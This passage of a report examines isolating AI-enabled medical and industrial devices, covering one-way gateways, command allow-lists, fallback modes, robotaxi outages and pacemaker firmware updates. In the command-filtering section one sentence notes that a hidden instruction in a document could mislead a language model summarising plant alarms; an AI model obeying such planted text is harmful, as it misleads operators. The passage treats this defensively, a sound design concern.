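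The Virtuoso and Concerto are also not on CISA's list of patched devices. For patients with these models, something worn outside the body may have been the only technical protection possible without surgery, but the shield remained a laboratory prototype.

### Opening the link for set periods

Few links need to be open all the time. The NCSC recommends "just-in-time" access, which means turning a connection on when someone needs it and off afterwards. NHS Digital advises hospitals to limit manufacturers' remote maintenance to scheduled or time-limited sessions, with extra checks on who is connecting.

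If a manufacturer's engineer needs two hours a month, the link can stay closed more than 99.7% of the time. This protects very well against someone scanning the internet for open connections, but much less against an intruder who has already broken into the engineer's computer and can wait for the next session. The owner also needs someone available at any hour to open the link when a machine fails, or the measure could prolong a breakdown.

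The Conexus radio already worked roughly this way outside the clinic, but it still accepted unchecked commands whenever it was on.

### Letting data out but not in

The NCSC wants every connection to an industrial site to start from inside. A pump controller may open a connection to a server but can't accept one, so outsiders scanning the network find nothing to connect to. If a supplier's engineer needs access, the engineer and the site both connect to an intermediate computer in a buffer network, where the owner can watch the session and end it.

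A connection started from inside can still bring data in. When a person opens a website, their computer sends the request, but the page comes from elsewhere. Medtronic's programmers fetched their own updates in the same way, and the danger was in what they might download. The rule blocks unsolicited connections from outside, but it does not stop harmful replies.

A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, goes further by making a reply physically impossible. In a common design, an optical fibre joins two circuit boards. The board on the protected side has a light source, and the board on the outside has only a light sensor, so neither malicious software nor a mistake in the settings can cause data to be sent back. To reverse the direction, someone would have to go to the site and change the equipment.

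A one-way gateway creates a problem for ordinary network software, because much of it needs replies. Most web traffic, for example, has traditionally used a protocol called TCP, in which two computers exchange opening messages before any data moves, and the receiver then confirms each part as it arrives. Across a one-way gateway, the first message gets through but the reply can't come back. The sender retries several times, then stops without having sent any data.

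A protocol that doesn't wait for replies, such as UDP, avoids this. Engineers can also put a helper computer on each side of the gateway. The inner one answers the equipment as though it were the real destination, then sends the data through in a one-way format. The outer one reassembles the data and passes it on.

With a one-way link, the inner computer can't confirm that a message arrived, and the outer one can't request a missing one. The usual remedy is to number the messages and send each more than once. If each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost, sending three cuts the chance of losing the message to one in a billion. But losses are often not independent. If the outer computer is switched off for an hour, it will miss all three copies unless the sender spreads them over a longer period. The sender can also keep a record for someone to collect later.

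A one-way gateway controls only the direction in which data travels. Private data can still leak out, and a faulty sensor can still send a false reading to the people outside. The NCSC also warns against installing two gateways in opposite directions and relying on ordinary software to manage the traffic between them, because this creates a two-way link that can let untrusted data in, despite the special hardware.

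A link that only carries data out of a device suits some AI systems but not others, depending on what they do. A model that looks for early signs of wear in a turbine can run on the receiving side, using the readings sent out, but a model that adjusts the turbine can't, because it would have to send commands back.

Heart implants are a poor fit for a strict one-way rule. Gollakota and colleagues explain that American radio rules normally allowed an implant to transmit only in response to a programmer, unless it detected a life-threatening condition. Such an implant has to be able to receive requests, so it makes more sense to limit what those requests can do.

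### Accepting only certain commands

An implant could answer a home monitor's request for data and ignore everything else the monitor sends. The nightly reports would continue, and a stolen or altered monitor could not change the patient's treatment.

St. Jude put this limit in the monitor instead of the implant, so an altered monitor could get around it. Halperin's team had argued in 2008 that an implant should not rely on outside equipment to enforce its safety rules. For example, they wrote that the implant itself should block the shock doctors use to test a new defibrillator unless its treatments are switched on. That rule would have prevented the sequence Bishop Fox's team demonstrated eight years later, in which they turned off the treatment and then triggered the shock.

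The NCSC recommends the same approach for industry. Filters at the edge of a network should let through only messages with an expected form and expected values, instead of trying to recognise every bad one. Some firewalls can tell a command that reads a value from one that changes it. But the firewall has to decrypt any encrypted traffic first, which makes the firewall a valuable target.

The agencies also want systems that monitor or analyse a plant to have no direct control over it. This rule is especially useful for AI. If a language model summarises alarms for the operators and can't send commands, a mistake or a hidden instruction in a document can mislead them but can't open a valve.

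A list of permitted commands can still let through a harmful one, because a pacing rate can be within the permitted range and wrong for the patient. The list also needs to include any command an emergency doctor might want, which gives an attacker more commands to use. Combining the list with a proximity requirement helps, since the implant could allow its data to be read from across a room but require contact for any change to treatment.

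### Using a separate network segment

The mildest option leaves the device's link unchanged but lets fewer machines reach it. NHS Digital suggests putting vulnerable medical devices on a network that contains only similar equipment and the services they need, with no direct connection to the outside. The NCSC would divide networks more finely, so that a sensor could exchange data with its own controller but not with the machine next to it.

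For some hospitals with Symbiq pumps, a separate network containing only the pumps and the server that updated their drug libraries might have been a better temporary measure than disconnecting the pumps from the hospital network. Staff would not have had to update the drug libraries manually. An attacker could not have reached the pumps through a receptionist's computer, but could still have reached all of them by breaking into the server.

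Segments can share cables and switches, with settings keeping their traffic apart, or they can be physically separated, sharing no active equipment. Shared equipment is cheaper and easier to rearrange, but a wrong setting can join two segments without anyone noticing. Physical separation prevents that mistake but requires buying and maintaining a second set of equipment.

Segmentation does not stop an attack from a machine already inside the segment, such as a contractor's infected laptop. A wireless network can also reach outside the building, so someone in the car park may be able to connect to a segment that looks closed on the network diagram. The NCSC regards segmentation as a temporary measure for equipment that no longer gets security updates, and wants the owner to set a timetable for replacing that equipment.

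## Whether the AI still works without the link

Before closing or narrowing a link, an owner needs to know what will stop working. An AI function stops when the link closes if it relies on the link to carry input to the model or output to where it is needed. If the input source, the model and the output's destination are all on the same side of the link, the function keeps working, at least for a while.

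| System | Where the input comes from | Where the computation runs | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart monitor with AccuRhythm | The implant | Medtronic's servers | The clinic's website |
| Automated insulin delivery | A glucose sensor on the body | Usually the pump, sometimes a phone | The pump |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Leads in the brain | The implant | The same leads |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Sensors on the car, and sometimes remote staff | The car | The car's steering and brakes |

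Insulin pumps and brain stimulators mostly use fixed rules, but they are useful comparisons because a learned model could replace those rules without changing the route the data takes.

### A heart monitor with its AI on a server

AccuRhythm, Medtronic's server-based filter for implanted heart monitors, checks the recordings an implant sends when it detects what might be atrial fibrillation or a pause in the heartbeat. It hides false alarms from clinic staff.

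In validation tests, AccuRhythm removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept 99.2% of the true ones, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*. For pauses, it removed 97.4% of false alerts and kept all the true ones. The study also counted alerts that needed no action, including repeats as well as false alarms, among 19,320 patients at 140 American clinics. A clinic with 600 patients would get about 2,110 of these alerts a year from monitors with AccuRhythm, 58% fewer than the 5,078 it would get from other monitors. But the other monitors came from four manufacturers and differed in more than their AI. When the comparison included only Medtronic monitors without AccuRhythm, the reduction was about half. Medtronic paid the publication fee, and two of the researchers work there.

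Scotland offers a better comparison, because its health service switched AccuRhythm on for existing patients in May 2025. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) followed 445 of them. Staff viewed 4,261 alerts before the switch and 2,509 after it, a fall of 41%. The filter accounts for only 1,007 of the 1,752 fewer alerts. The implants also sent fewer alerts, possibly because the second period was shorter. The study describes 12 months on each side of the switch, but it was published only 11 months afterwards.

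A more reliable figure is that AccuRhythm removed 1,007 of 3,516 alerts (29%) while it was running. The Scottish clinics would lose that benefit if they still received the recordings but had no access to the servers' AI.

When a patient's home monitor is offline, the clinic stops receiving recordings and loses the use of the filter. The implant keeps recording, but staff who read it directly at the next visit would presumably have to sort out the false alarms themselves. Disconnection is not rare, as 104 of the 445 Scottish patients were disconnected at times.

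Running the model on a server had a large advantage, because it let Medtronic give patients with older implants an AI filter without changing the implants. All but seven of the Scottish patients had an older implant, the Reveal LINQ, which could not use AccuRhythm when the American study was done.

Other companies' filters can also depend on a link. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* tested one on recordings that implants had already sent to a monitoring platform called Implicity. The filter removed 76% of the false positives and kept 98.6% of the true positives, but it can't check a recording that hasn't been transmitted.

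### Insulin delivery, where the radio is part of the treatment

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a pump by short-range radio. A control algorithm works out how much insulin the person needs, and the pump delivers it. The sensor and the pump are usually separate devices on different parts of the body, so the automated treatment depends on the radio link between them.

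If someone cuts that radio link, the algorithm has no current glucose reading. Most systems wait a short time and then return to a preset background rate of insulin. The wearer has to check their own glucose and decide on any extra doses, as pump users did before automation. The loss probably matters most at night, because the pump can no longer reduce insulin when a sleeping person's glucose starts to fall.

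The same system often has a second link, from a phone to the manufacturer's servers, which lets a clinic or a parent see the readings. If the algorithm runs on the pump, the owner can cut this link and the dosing will continue. If it runs on the phone, dosing also depends on the link between phone and pump. An app that calculates doses in the cloud would need an internet connection for dosing too.

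An owner worried about the sensor's radio therefore has to limit it rather than remove it. For example, the pump can accept readings only from its paired sensor and cap the dose regardless of the readings.

### Brain stimulation, where the loop stays inside the body

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through leads in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers the same stimulation until someone changes the setting. An adaptive stimulator also measures the brain's electrical activity through the leads and raises or lowers the stimulation in response. The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in 2025.

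Medtronic's implant measures, calculates and stimulates on its own, so it would keep adapting the stimulation with every outside link closed. But the patient would lose the handheld controller, and the doctor could no longer correct the thresholds at which the stimulation changes. A threshold that suits the patient now may not suit them in a few months, for example after a change of medication.

In some research systems for the same treatment, the implant sends brain signals to a computer outside the body, which runs the algorithm and returns commands by radio. This allows a larger model, but the treatment stops adapting if the radio link fails, and the implant has to accept radio commands that change the treatment. Running the model in the implant removes both problems.

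### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs its driving software on the car, so the car can steer, brake and respond to traffic without waiting for a distant server. But when the software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a request to remote staff, and these requests caused serious problems on 20 December 2025.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for the answer.

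Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's utilities regulator in January. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

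The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes for an answer.

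A small excess of requests can produce long delays. In an invented example, staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. But a waiting car may trap the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that photographs from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they deal with each request separately.

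The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact altogether. In its filing, Waymo blamed the number of requests and didn't mention lost signals. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If so, a working link can be useless when nobody is free at the other end, and an owner who tests only for a signal would miss this.

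Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for less help. This should help in a similar blackout, but the car presumably learns about the blackout over the same mobile link, which might fail first in an earthquake. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). That seems fair, particularly as Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Waymo's cars were in 15 American cities and still meeting situations they were not prepared for.

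### Baidu's taxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating its cause the next day. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind.

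*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, who couldn't reach customer service and, after about half an hour, heard a recorded message in the car mention a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that so many cars stopping together pointed to lost contact with Baidu's central system rather than a fault in the driving software. This is plausible, but a bad software update sent to every car could also make many of them stop together.

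If Zhu is right, the cars stopped even though they had what they needed to drive. Engineers often make a working connection a condition for operating, so that staff can step in if something goes wrong. That can be sensible, but it means that besides tracing the data, the owner has to find out whether the manufacturer has programmed the device to stop when it loses contact.

### Hidden dependencies

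A device can depend on a link for services unrelated to its main job. The Australian Signals Directorate lists several that industrial equipment often shares with office networks, including logins, time signals, certificates, storage and the name service that lets computers find one another. Isolation cuts off all of these, and the effects can take anywhere from a second to several months to appear.

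| Dependency | What it provides | When its loss is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Name service | Finds another computer's address | Almost at once |
| Login service | Checks who a member of staff is | The next time someone logs in |
| Licence check | Confirms that the owner has paid for the software | After any grace period |
| Certificate service | Renews the proof of a computer's identity | When the current certificate expires |
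| Time signal | Corrects the device's clock | Gradually, as the clock drifts |
| Map updates | Show changes to roads or buildings | When the device reaches a place that has changed |

Certificates are easy to overlook because they remain valid for weeks after the link is cut. Suppose a certificate lasts 90 days and the device renews it when 30 days remain. If the owner cuts the link on a random day, the certificate has between 30 and 90 days left. The device will still work if tested that day, but two months later it may be unable to exchange data with neighbouring devices.

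Without a link to correct it, an ordinary quartz clock might drift by 20 parts per million, which is under two seconds a day but more than ten minutes a year. This hardly matters for a sensor that reports a temperature. For an insulin pump whose background rate changes with the time of day, an error of ten minutes would not matter much, but an error of hours would matter a great deal. A badly wrong clock can also make a valid certificate look expired, so losing time synchronization can disable other services that rely on certificates.

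The Australian guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency. For example, if a plant isolates one controller while its neighbour stays online, the first may still get its time from the second. In a real emergency, both would lose their time source. The guide also recommends keeping a paper copy of the isolation plan, which would help if isolation cut staff off from the server holding the only other copy. Engineers could also set the clock forward on a spare machine to look for certificate and licence failures that a short test would miss.

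The manufacturer itself is often a dependency. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a 2026 SANS Institute survey that asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation supplier disappeared tomorrow. Only 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely, and 58% would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year. The answers suggest that few plants are as independent as their network diagrams might imply, although losing a supplier is worse than losing a link to one, since spare parts and engineers go too.

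### What the device does instead

A fallback mode is the simpler behaviour a device switches to when its AI or link is unavailable. SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* summarises advice from CISA and its partners. Its examples for industrial AI are manual control, a frozen setting and an isolated observation mode. In observation mode, the model can still take readings but no longer affects the process.

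A frozen setting is safe only while conditions stay close to what they were when it froze. For example, an AI might balance the flow into and out of a tank. If the outflow freezes at 95 litres a minute while 100 litres a minute come in, a tank with 600 litres of spare room overflows after two hours. With 6,000 litres of spare room, it overflows after 20 hours. The owner can calculate in advance how long staff would have to take over.

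The medical devices differ greatly in how long a patient can manage without the AI. An adaptive brain stimulator can fall back on constant stimulation, which doctors used for decades before the adaptive kind existed, so the patient may manage on it for years. A person can also rely on an insulin pump's preset rate for a long time if they check their glucose. But stopping the pump is dangerous because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours of losing it.

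Stopping is a good fallback for a taxi at the side of a quiet street, but on an elevated road in Wuhan it left passengers sitting in a traffic lane. Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over by themselves. That would require enough of the driving software to keep running without the link to find a safe place, which should be possible in a car with its own sensors.

Waiting also uses power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Nobody had cut a link in that case, but a car waiting for remote help can also run out of battery, and then an answer from staff won't move it.

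Remote surgery leaves less time to respond than any of these. If a surgeon operates a robot from another city and the connection drops halfway through, freezing the instruments may prevent a wrong cut but doesn't finish the operation, so someone in the room has to be able to take over. In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots that covers delays and wireless technology (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots with autonomous or remote functions.

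### Whether people can still run it by hand

Many industrial plans rely on staff taking over from the computers. In November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, warned that only 15% of survey respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, attributes the figure to the SANS Institute, a security training company. SANS (2026) had presented the results a week earlier, on 10 November.

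*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a SANS survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. It asked whether their critical processes could continue safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central computer control. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. It is worrying that the largest group did not know, but their uncertainty also means the survey doesn't show that the other 85% of plants would fail. The respondents were judging their own plants, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

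A serious attack can cause an outage much longer than two days. According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware incidents that respondents reported put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% did so for one to three months. A plant that can run by hand for only two days would still have to stop in many of these cases unless it could restore some of its computers sooner.

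Senior executives were much more optimistic. In a separate SANS survey, all of them expected production to continue if their office computers were fully compromised, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time by hand. The other survey asked about operating without central control, whereas an attack on office computers may leave the plant's own control system intact, so the results don't directly contradict each other. SANS didn't say how many executives answered. Still, only 58% of their organisations required plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to work the valves by hand, to attend emergency exercises.

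An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual running. The gap between that figure and 15% doesn't show that readiness has fallen, because it is much easier to practise a plan than to run a plant safely for two days.

Manual skill can also fade as automation improves. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. If an AI has run a process well for ten years, the people who remember how to run it without help may have retired. Regular practice is the remedy, but it takes staff time and may reduce output that day.

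Some systems can't run without an outside connection. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that older industrial systems sometimes can't be isolated "without creating serious operational problems". The Australian guide acknowledges this limit for services that depend on the internet or on widely scattered sites, and advises their owners to strengthen the boundary around the equipment and be ready to rebuild it quickly.

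### A smaller model on the device

If a function stops because its model is on a server, the manufacturer could put a smaller model on the device. Engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one, remove parts of a model that contribute little, or store its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, less precisely. A model with one million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each, or 1 megabyte at 8 bits each. The wearable heart monitor that Marsili and colleagues built used only 6 kilobytes, enough for about 6,000 parameters at 8 bits each.

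Nobody seems to have published a test that runs AccuRhythm and an on-device model on the same recordings and compares their accuracy, power use and memory. The separate results don't show which performs better. AccuRhythm cut false alerts by 88.2% and Marsili's monitor was 98% accurate, but the lower figure doesn't mean AccuRhythm is worse, because it sees only recordings that an implant has already flagged, which are the difficult ones.

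A small model looks more promising as a second check inside the implant than as a replacement for the existing detector. Suppose the model checks every half-minute of a healthy person's heartbeat and is wrong 2% of the time. With 2,880 half-minutes in a day, it would raise about 58 false alarms daily. If it checked only the few episodes that a simpler detector had flagged, a 2% error rate would be excellent, and the model would use much less power because it would rarely run.

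Such a check might save some battery. Running the model takes energy, but the implant would save the energy of transmitting alarms that the model rejected. Whether it saves energy overall depends on the chip, the radio and the number of false alarms, so the manufacturer would have to measure it. The check also creates a safety risk, because if the implant deletes a recording that the model wrongly rejected, no doctor can find the mistake. Keeping the rejected recordings for the next clinic visit would help, as long as the memory doesn't fill up.

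The manufacturer would also find it harder to improve a model inside an implant than one on a server. The Scottish patients with older implants got AccuRhythm only because it ran outside the implant.

A factory or hospital has more options, because its AI doesn't have to fit inside the machine it serves. The owner can run a full-sized model on a mains-powered computer near the equipment, within the isolated network. The model will then work without the internet if the computer doesn't need an outside login or licence check to start.

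## What is lost when updates stop arriving

A device that runs its AI locally may work for years without a network connection, but it will keep the same software, including any flaws. The radio or cable that lets an attacker change a device often also delivers fixes. An owner who disconnects it because of a known flaw makes the flaw harder for attackers to reach, but also makes it harder to fix.

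How much a device loses when a link is cut depends on which link delivers its updates. In the best-documented example, Abbott's pacemakers, the update required a clinic visit, and most patients did not get it even though no link had been cut.

### Abbott's pacemaker update

In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware for pacemakers that Abbott had acquired with St. Jude Medical, the company in the Merlin@home dispute. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the total at 750,000. With the new firmware, a pacemaker would check that any equipment contacting it was authorised. It would also accept fewer commands by radio and stop sending unencrypted data, RAPS reported.

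Pacemakers made from 28 August onwards came with the new firmware. Patients with older ones had to go to a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The Cardiac Society of Australia and New Zealand (CSANZ) warned in *Software upgrade info* that this mode could cause symptoms in some patients, and told doctors to find out beforehand whether the patient depended on the pacemaker. According to Fornell (2017), the FDA suggested updating dependent patients' pacemakers where temporary pacing was available. The agency also wanted clinics to print or save each patient's settings in case the update erased them.

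In April 2018 the FDA approved similar firmware for 11 families of Abbott defibrillators. Mulero (2018), in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, described the earlier upgrade as "applied to" 465,000 pacemakers, but 465,000 was the number that needed it. The defibrillator update also addressed a danger unrelated to hacking. Lithium clusters could form in some batteries and drain them quickly, leaving the device unable to deliver a shock. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that the new firmware made the defibrillator vibrate to warn the patient. A patient who skipped the security update would also miss this warning.

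The implant received the firmware fix through the short-range wand. Switching off the longer-range radio would therefore end home monitoring but presumably not updates, as long as the wand still worked. An implant with no links at all could not have received the fix.

The FDA advised doing the update at a regular appointment, which avoided a special trip but still took staff time. If explaining the risks, saving the settings and installing the firmware took 15 minutes per patient, updating 465,000 patients' devices would take about 116,000 staff hours, or 58 people working full time for a year.

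### The risk of installing it

Abbott estimated the chance of failure from its experience with earlier firmware updates. Applied to all 465,000 American pacemakers, its rates give these totals:

| What goes wrong | Abbott's rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

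Clinics can usually fix the first two problems by trying again or re-entering the saved settings. A pacemaker that stops working completely needs replacing, and a patient who depends on it is in immediate danger.

The results were close to what Abbott had predicted. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) counted about 406,000 pacemaker and defibrillator updates worldwide over two years, with complications in 0.032% of them, or about 130 patients. Around 80 felt discomfort from the backup pacing, about 16 needed another operation, and roughly one had a major problem such as fainting. The count probably misses some mild symptoms that clinics did not report, but a clinic would be unlikely to overlook an unplanned operation.

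Defibrillators had fewer complications than pacemakers, but they could not deliver shocks during the three-minute update. To reduce that risk, the clinic's programming device would not start the update if the patient's heart was beating fast. In a few older models, a hardware fault could leave the defibrillator stuck in backup mode after the update, and some patients had to have theirs removed. Abbott prepared new software for the programming device to detect the fault in advance, but before a clinic could use it to update these patients safely, the software also needed regulatory approval and a visit from a company representative.

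The update carried a one-time 0.003% chance of complete failure, or about one in 33,000, whereas an attack could come in any year. For someone who will keep the pacemaker for five more years, the two risks are equal if attackers disable one pacemaker per 167,000 patient-years. That rate lies between the earlier illustrative limits on the attack rate, which were one per 1.7 million patient-years if every attack came to light and one per 17,000 if only one in a hundred did. The lack of reported attacks therefore can't show whether the update or an attack is the larger risk.

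The circumstances favour updating, because trained staff are present if a pacemaker fails during an update in a clinic, but probably not if an attacker disables it. Waiting still seems quite reasonable for a patient who depends on the pacemaker and is due for a replacement in six months.

### Why three patients in four went without

A study cited in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* found that 25% of patients got the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Abbott estimated in 2019 that about 25% of all its active pacemakers and defibrillators had the update. A January 2022 news release from the publisher Elsevier, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks*, put the figure at 24% of eligible devices. These counts cover different groups, and the last may be based on older data, but none is evidence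 that many patients got the update later.

The release gives two explanations. Doctors knew of no patient harmed by a cyberattack, so the update may not have seemed urgent, and they had read reports that it could permanently disable an implant. Many also had little experience weighing the two dangers. Stephanie Domas, a medical security engineer, said in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that this was the first time doctors had really had to decide whether to fix a cyber-threat when the fix itself could hurt the patient. The programmer's design may also have contributed. Its summary screen showed an alert when an update was available, but after declining once, a doctor had to look for the option on another screen.

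St. Jude and then Abbott sent new software to the bedside monitors remotely, and it reached nearly 100% of those in active use. This figure excludes monitors that patients had unplugged, so the share of all monitors was lower. Even so, the contrast between nearly all and about a quarter is the clearest evidence in this case of how much automatic delivery helps.

### An update that reached only half the system

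The difference between the two routes created a new danger. The Elsevier release describes a woman in Virginia, treated by Xiaoxiao Qian and colleagues, who had received two shocks from her Abbott defibrillator without feeling ill beforehand. Her home monitor had the new software, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware.

The monitor and the defibrillator had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The defibrillator treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode, in which it would shock any rhythm above 146 beats a minute. The woman had a history of atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 150, which doesn't normally call for a shock. The doctors concluded that this was the most likely cause, although the backup mode had kept no heart recording to confirm it. They restored her settings, updated the firmware and sent her home.

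A defence against attacks, rather than an attack, had probably caused the patient's shocks, because only one half of the system had received its update. This was the first reported case, but almost 75% of the affected Abbott defibrillators were running the same combination. Unplugging the monitor would presumably have prevented the fault but also ended her monitoring. The firmware update fixed the fault without that loss. Anyone planning to cut a link should first find out which parts of the system exchange data and bring them all up to date.

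### Four ways to deliver an update

| Route | Speed | Labour | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the internet to the device | Hours or days, if the device is online | Very little | One bad or forged update can reach every device |
| Through a home monitor | Days to months, if the patient keeps it plugged in | Very little | The monitor needs the power to rewrite the implant |
| At a clinic | The next appointment, or never | A member of staff for each patient | Failure during the update, or a compromised programmer |
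| By USB | Whenever someone can bring it | A visit to each machine | An infected stick, or the wrong version |

Abbott's automatic updates changed only the home monitors. Updating implants through the monitors would be much quicker than waiting for appointments, but the implants would have to accept firmware from a device in the patient's home. Bishop Fox's team had used a modified home monitor to make a defibrillator deliver a shock. A strict check on the firmware's source would reduce the danger, but a pacemaker could still fail halfway through an update at home, so there is also a good medical reason for the clinic visit.

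Manufacturers can update a machine with no network by USB, as Medtronic did for its programmers in 2018, but someone has to bring the update to the machine, and a manufacturer with few representatives will reach some places late. Regional approval adds to the delay. When Abbott had to correct its programmer software for a newer pacemaker, the American version was ready first. The correction was expected around January 2025 in Europe and Asia and by mid-2025 in Canada, according to the Heart Rhythm Society.

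### How long hospitals take

Hospitals are slow to update their equipment even when it is connected. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US health department, said in August 2025 that patching a weakness in health care takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries (CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*).

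The number is widely repeated, but its origin is hard to judge. Hodson (2026), reporting on a research contract for Siemens Healthineers, repeated it and cited an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. That essay, Brundage's *Operation Patchlight*, linked the hospital statistics to slides from ARPA-H, a research funding agency within O'Neill's own department. ARPA-H had prepared the slides in 2024 for teams interested in UPGRADE, its programme to speed up patching in hospitals. The three apparent sources may well be only one, ARPA-H, which was making the case for its own programme.

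None of the three later accounts explains which equipment the average covers, what starting point the delay was measured from, or how machines that never got a patch were counted. The way those machines were counted could change the average a great deal. If a hospital patches half its pumps after 100 days and never patches the rest, the average for the patched pumps is 100 days, which makes the hospital look much better at patching than it is.

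The security-testing company Cobalt found that health care organisations had fixed 57.4% of the serious weaknesses its testers reported (Sutherland, 2025, *Healthcare Resolves Less Than Two-Thirds of “Serious” Security Findings*). The median time to fix one was 58 days, but the half-life, the time it takes to fix half of all findings including those still open, was 244 days. These weaknesses were in all kinds of systems, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the figure of 491 days for medical equipment. Health care ranked tenth of 13 sectors for speed, which supports the general claim that it is slow.

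The reasons for the delay are easier to establish than its length. ARPA-H attributes it to the number of devices, the shortage of technical staff and the difficulty of taking equipment out of use. A specialist interviewed in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024) said that a patch approved by the manufacturer may still disrupt a particular hospital's mix of devices. ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020) advises hospitals not to patch a medical device without specific guidance from its manufacturer.

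If most of the delay in updating a device comes from testing and scheduling, disconnecting the device adds relatively little to it. For example, if a hospital takes 491 days to update a connected pump, and a technician would need 30 more to reach a disconnected one, the wait grows by only 6%. If ARPA-H succeeds in cutting the process to five days, the same 30 days would make the wait seven times as long. Disconnection therefore lengthens the wait proportionally more in hospitals that patch quickly.

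AI is already speeding up the writing of patches. In an August 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems repaired 61% of the flaws that organisers had planted in software, taking 45 minutes on average. Models have become much more capable since. But writing a patch quickly does little to protect a pump that doesn't receive it for more than a year, and in the meantime attackers can study the published patch to learn where the weakness is.

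Some devices no longer receive updates, so their owners only have to weigh the other uses of a network connection against its danger. In a 2026 survey reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain*, 28% of health care organisations said they used devices that manufacturers no longer supported, and 44% admitted that such devices had known, unpatched weaknesses, though the two percentages may describe different groups of respondents.

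### When the model no longer fits

Updates to a device that contains AI can maintain its accuracy as well as fix security flaws. Even an unchanged learned model can become less accurate when the world stops resembling its training data.

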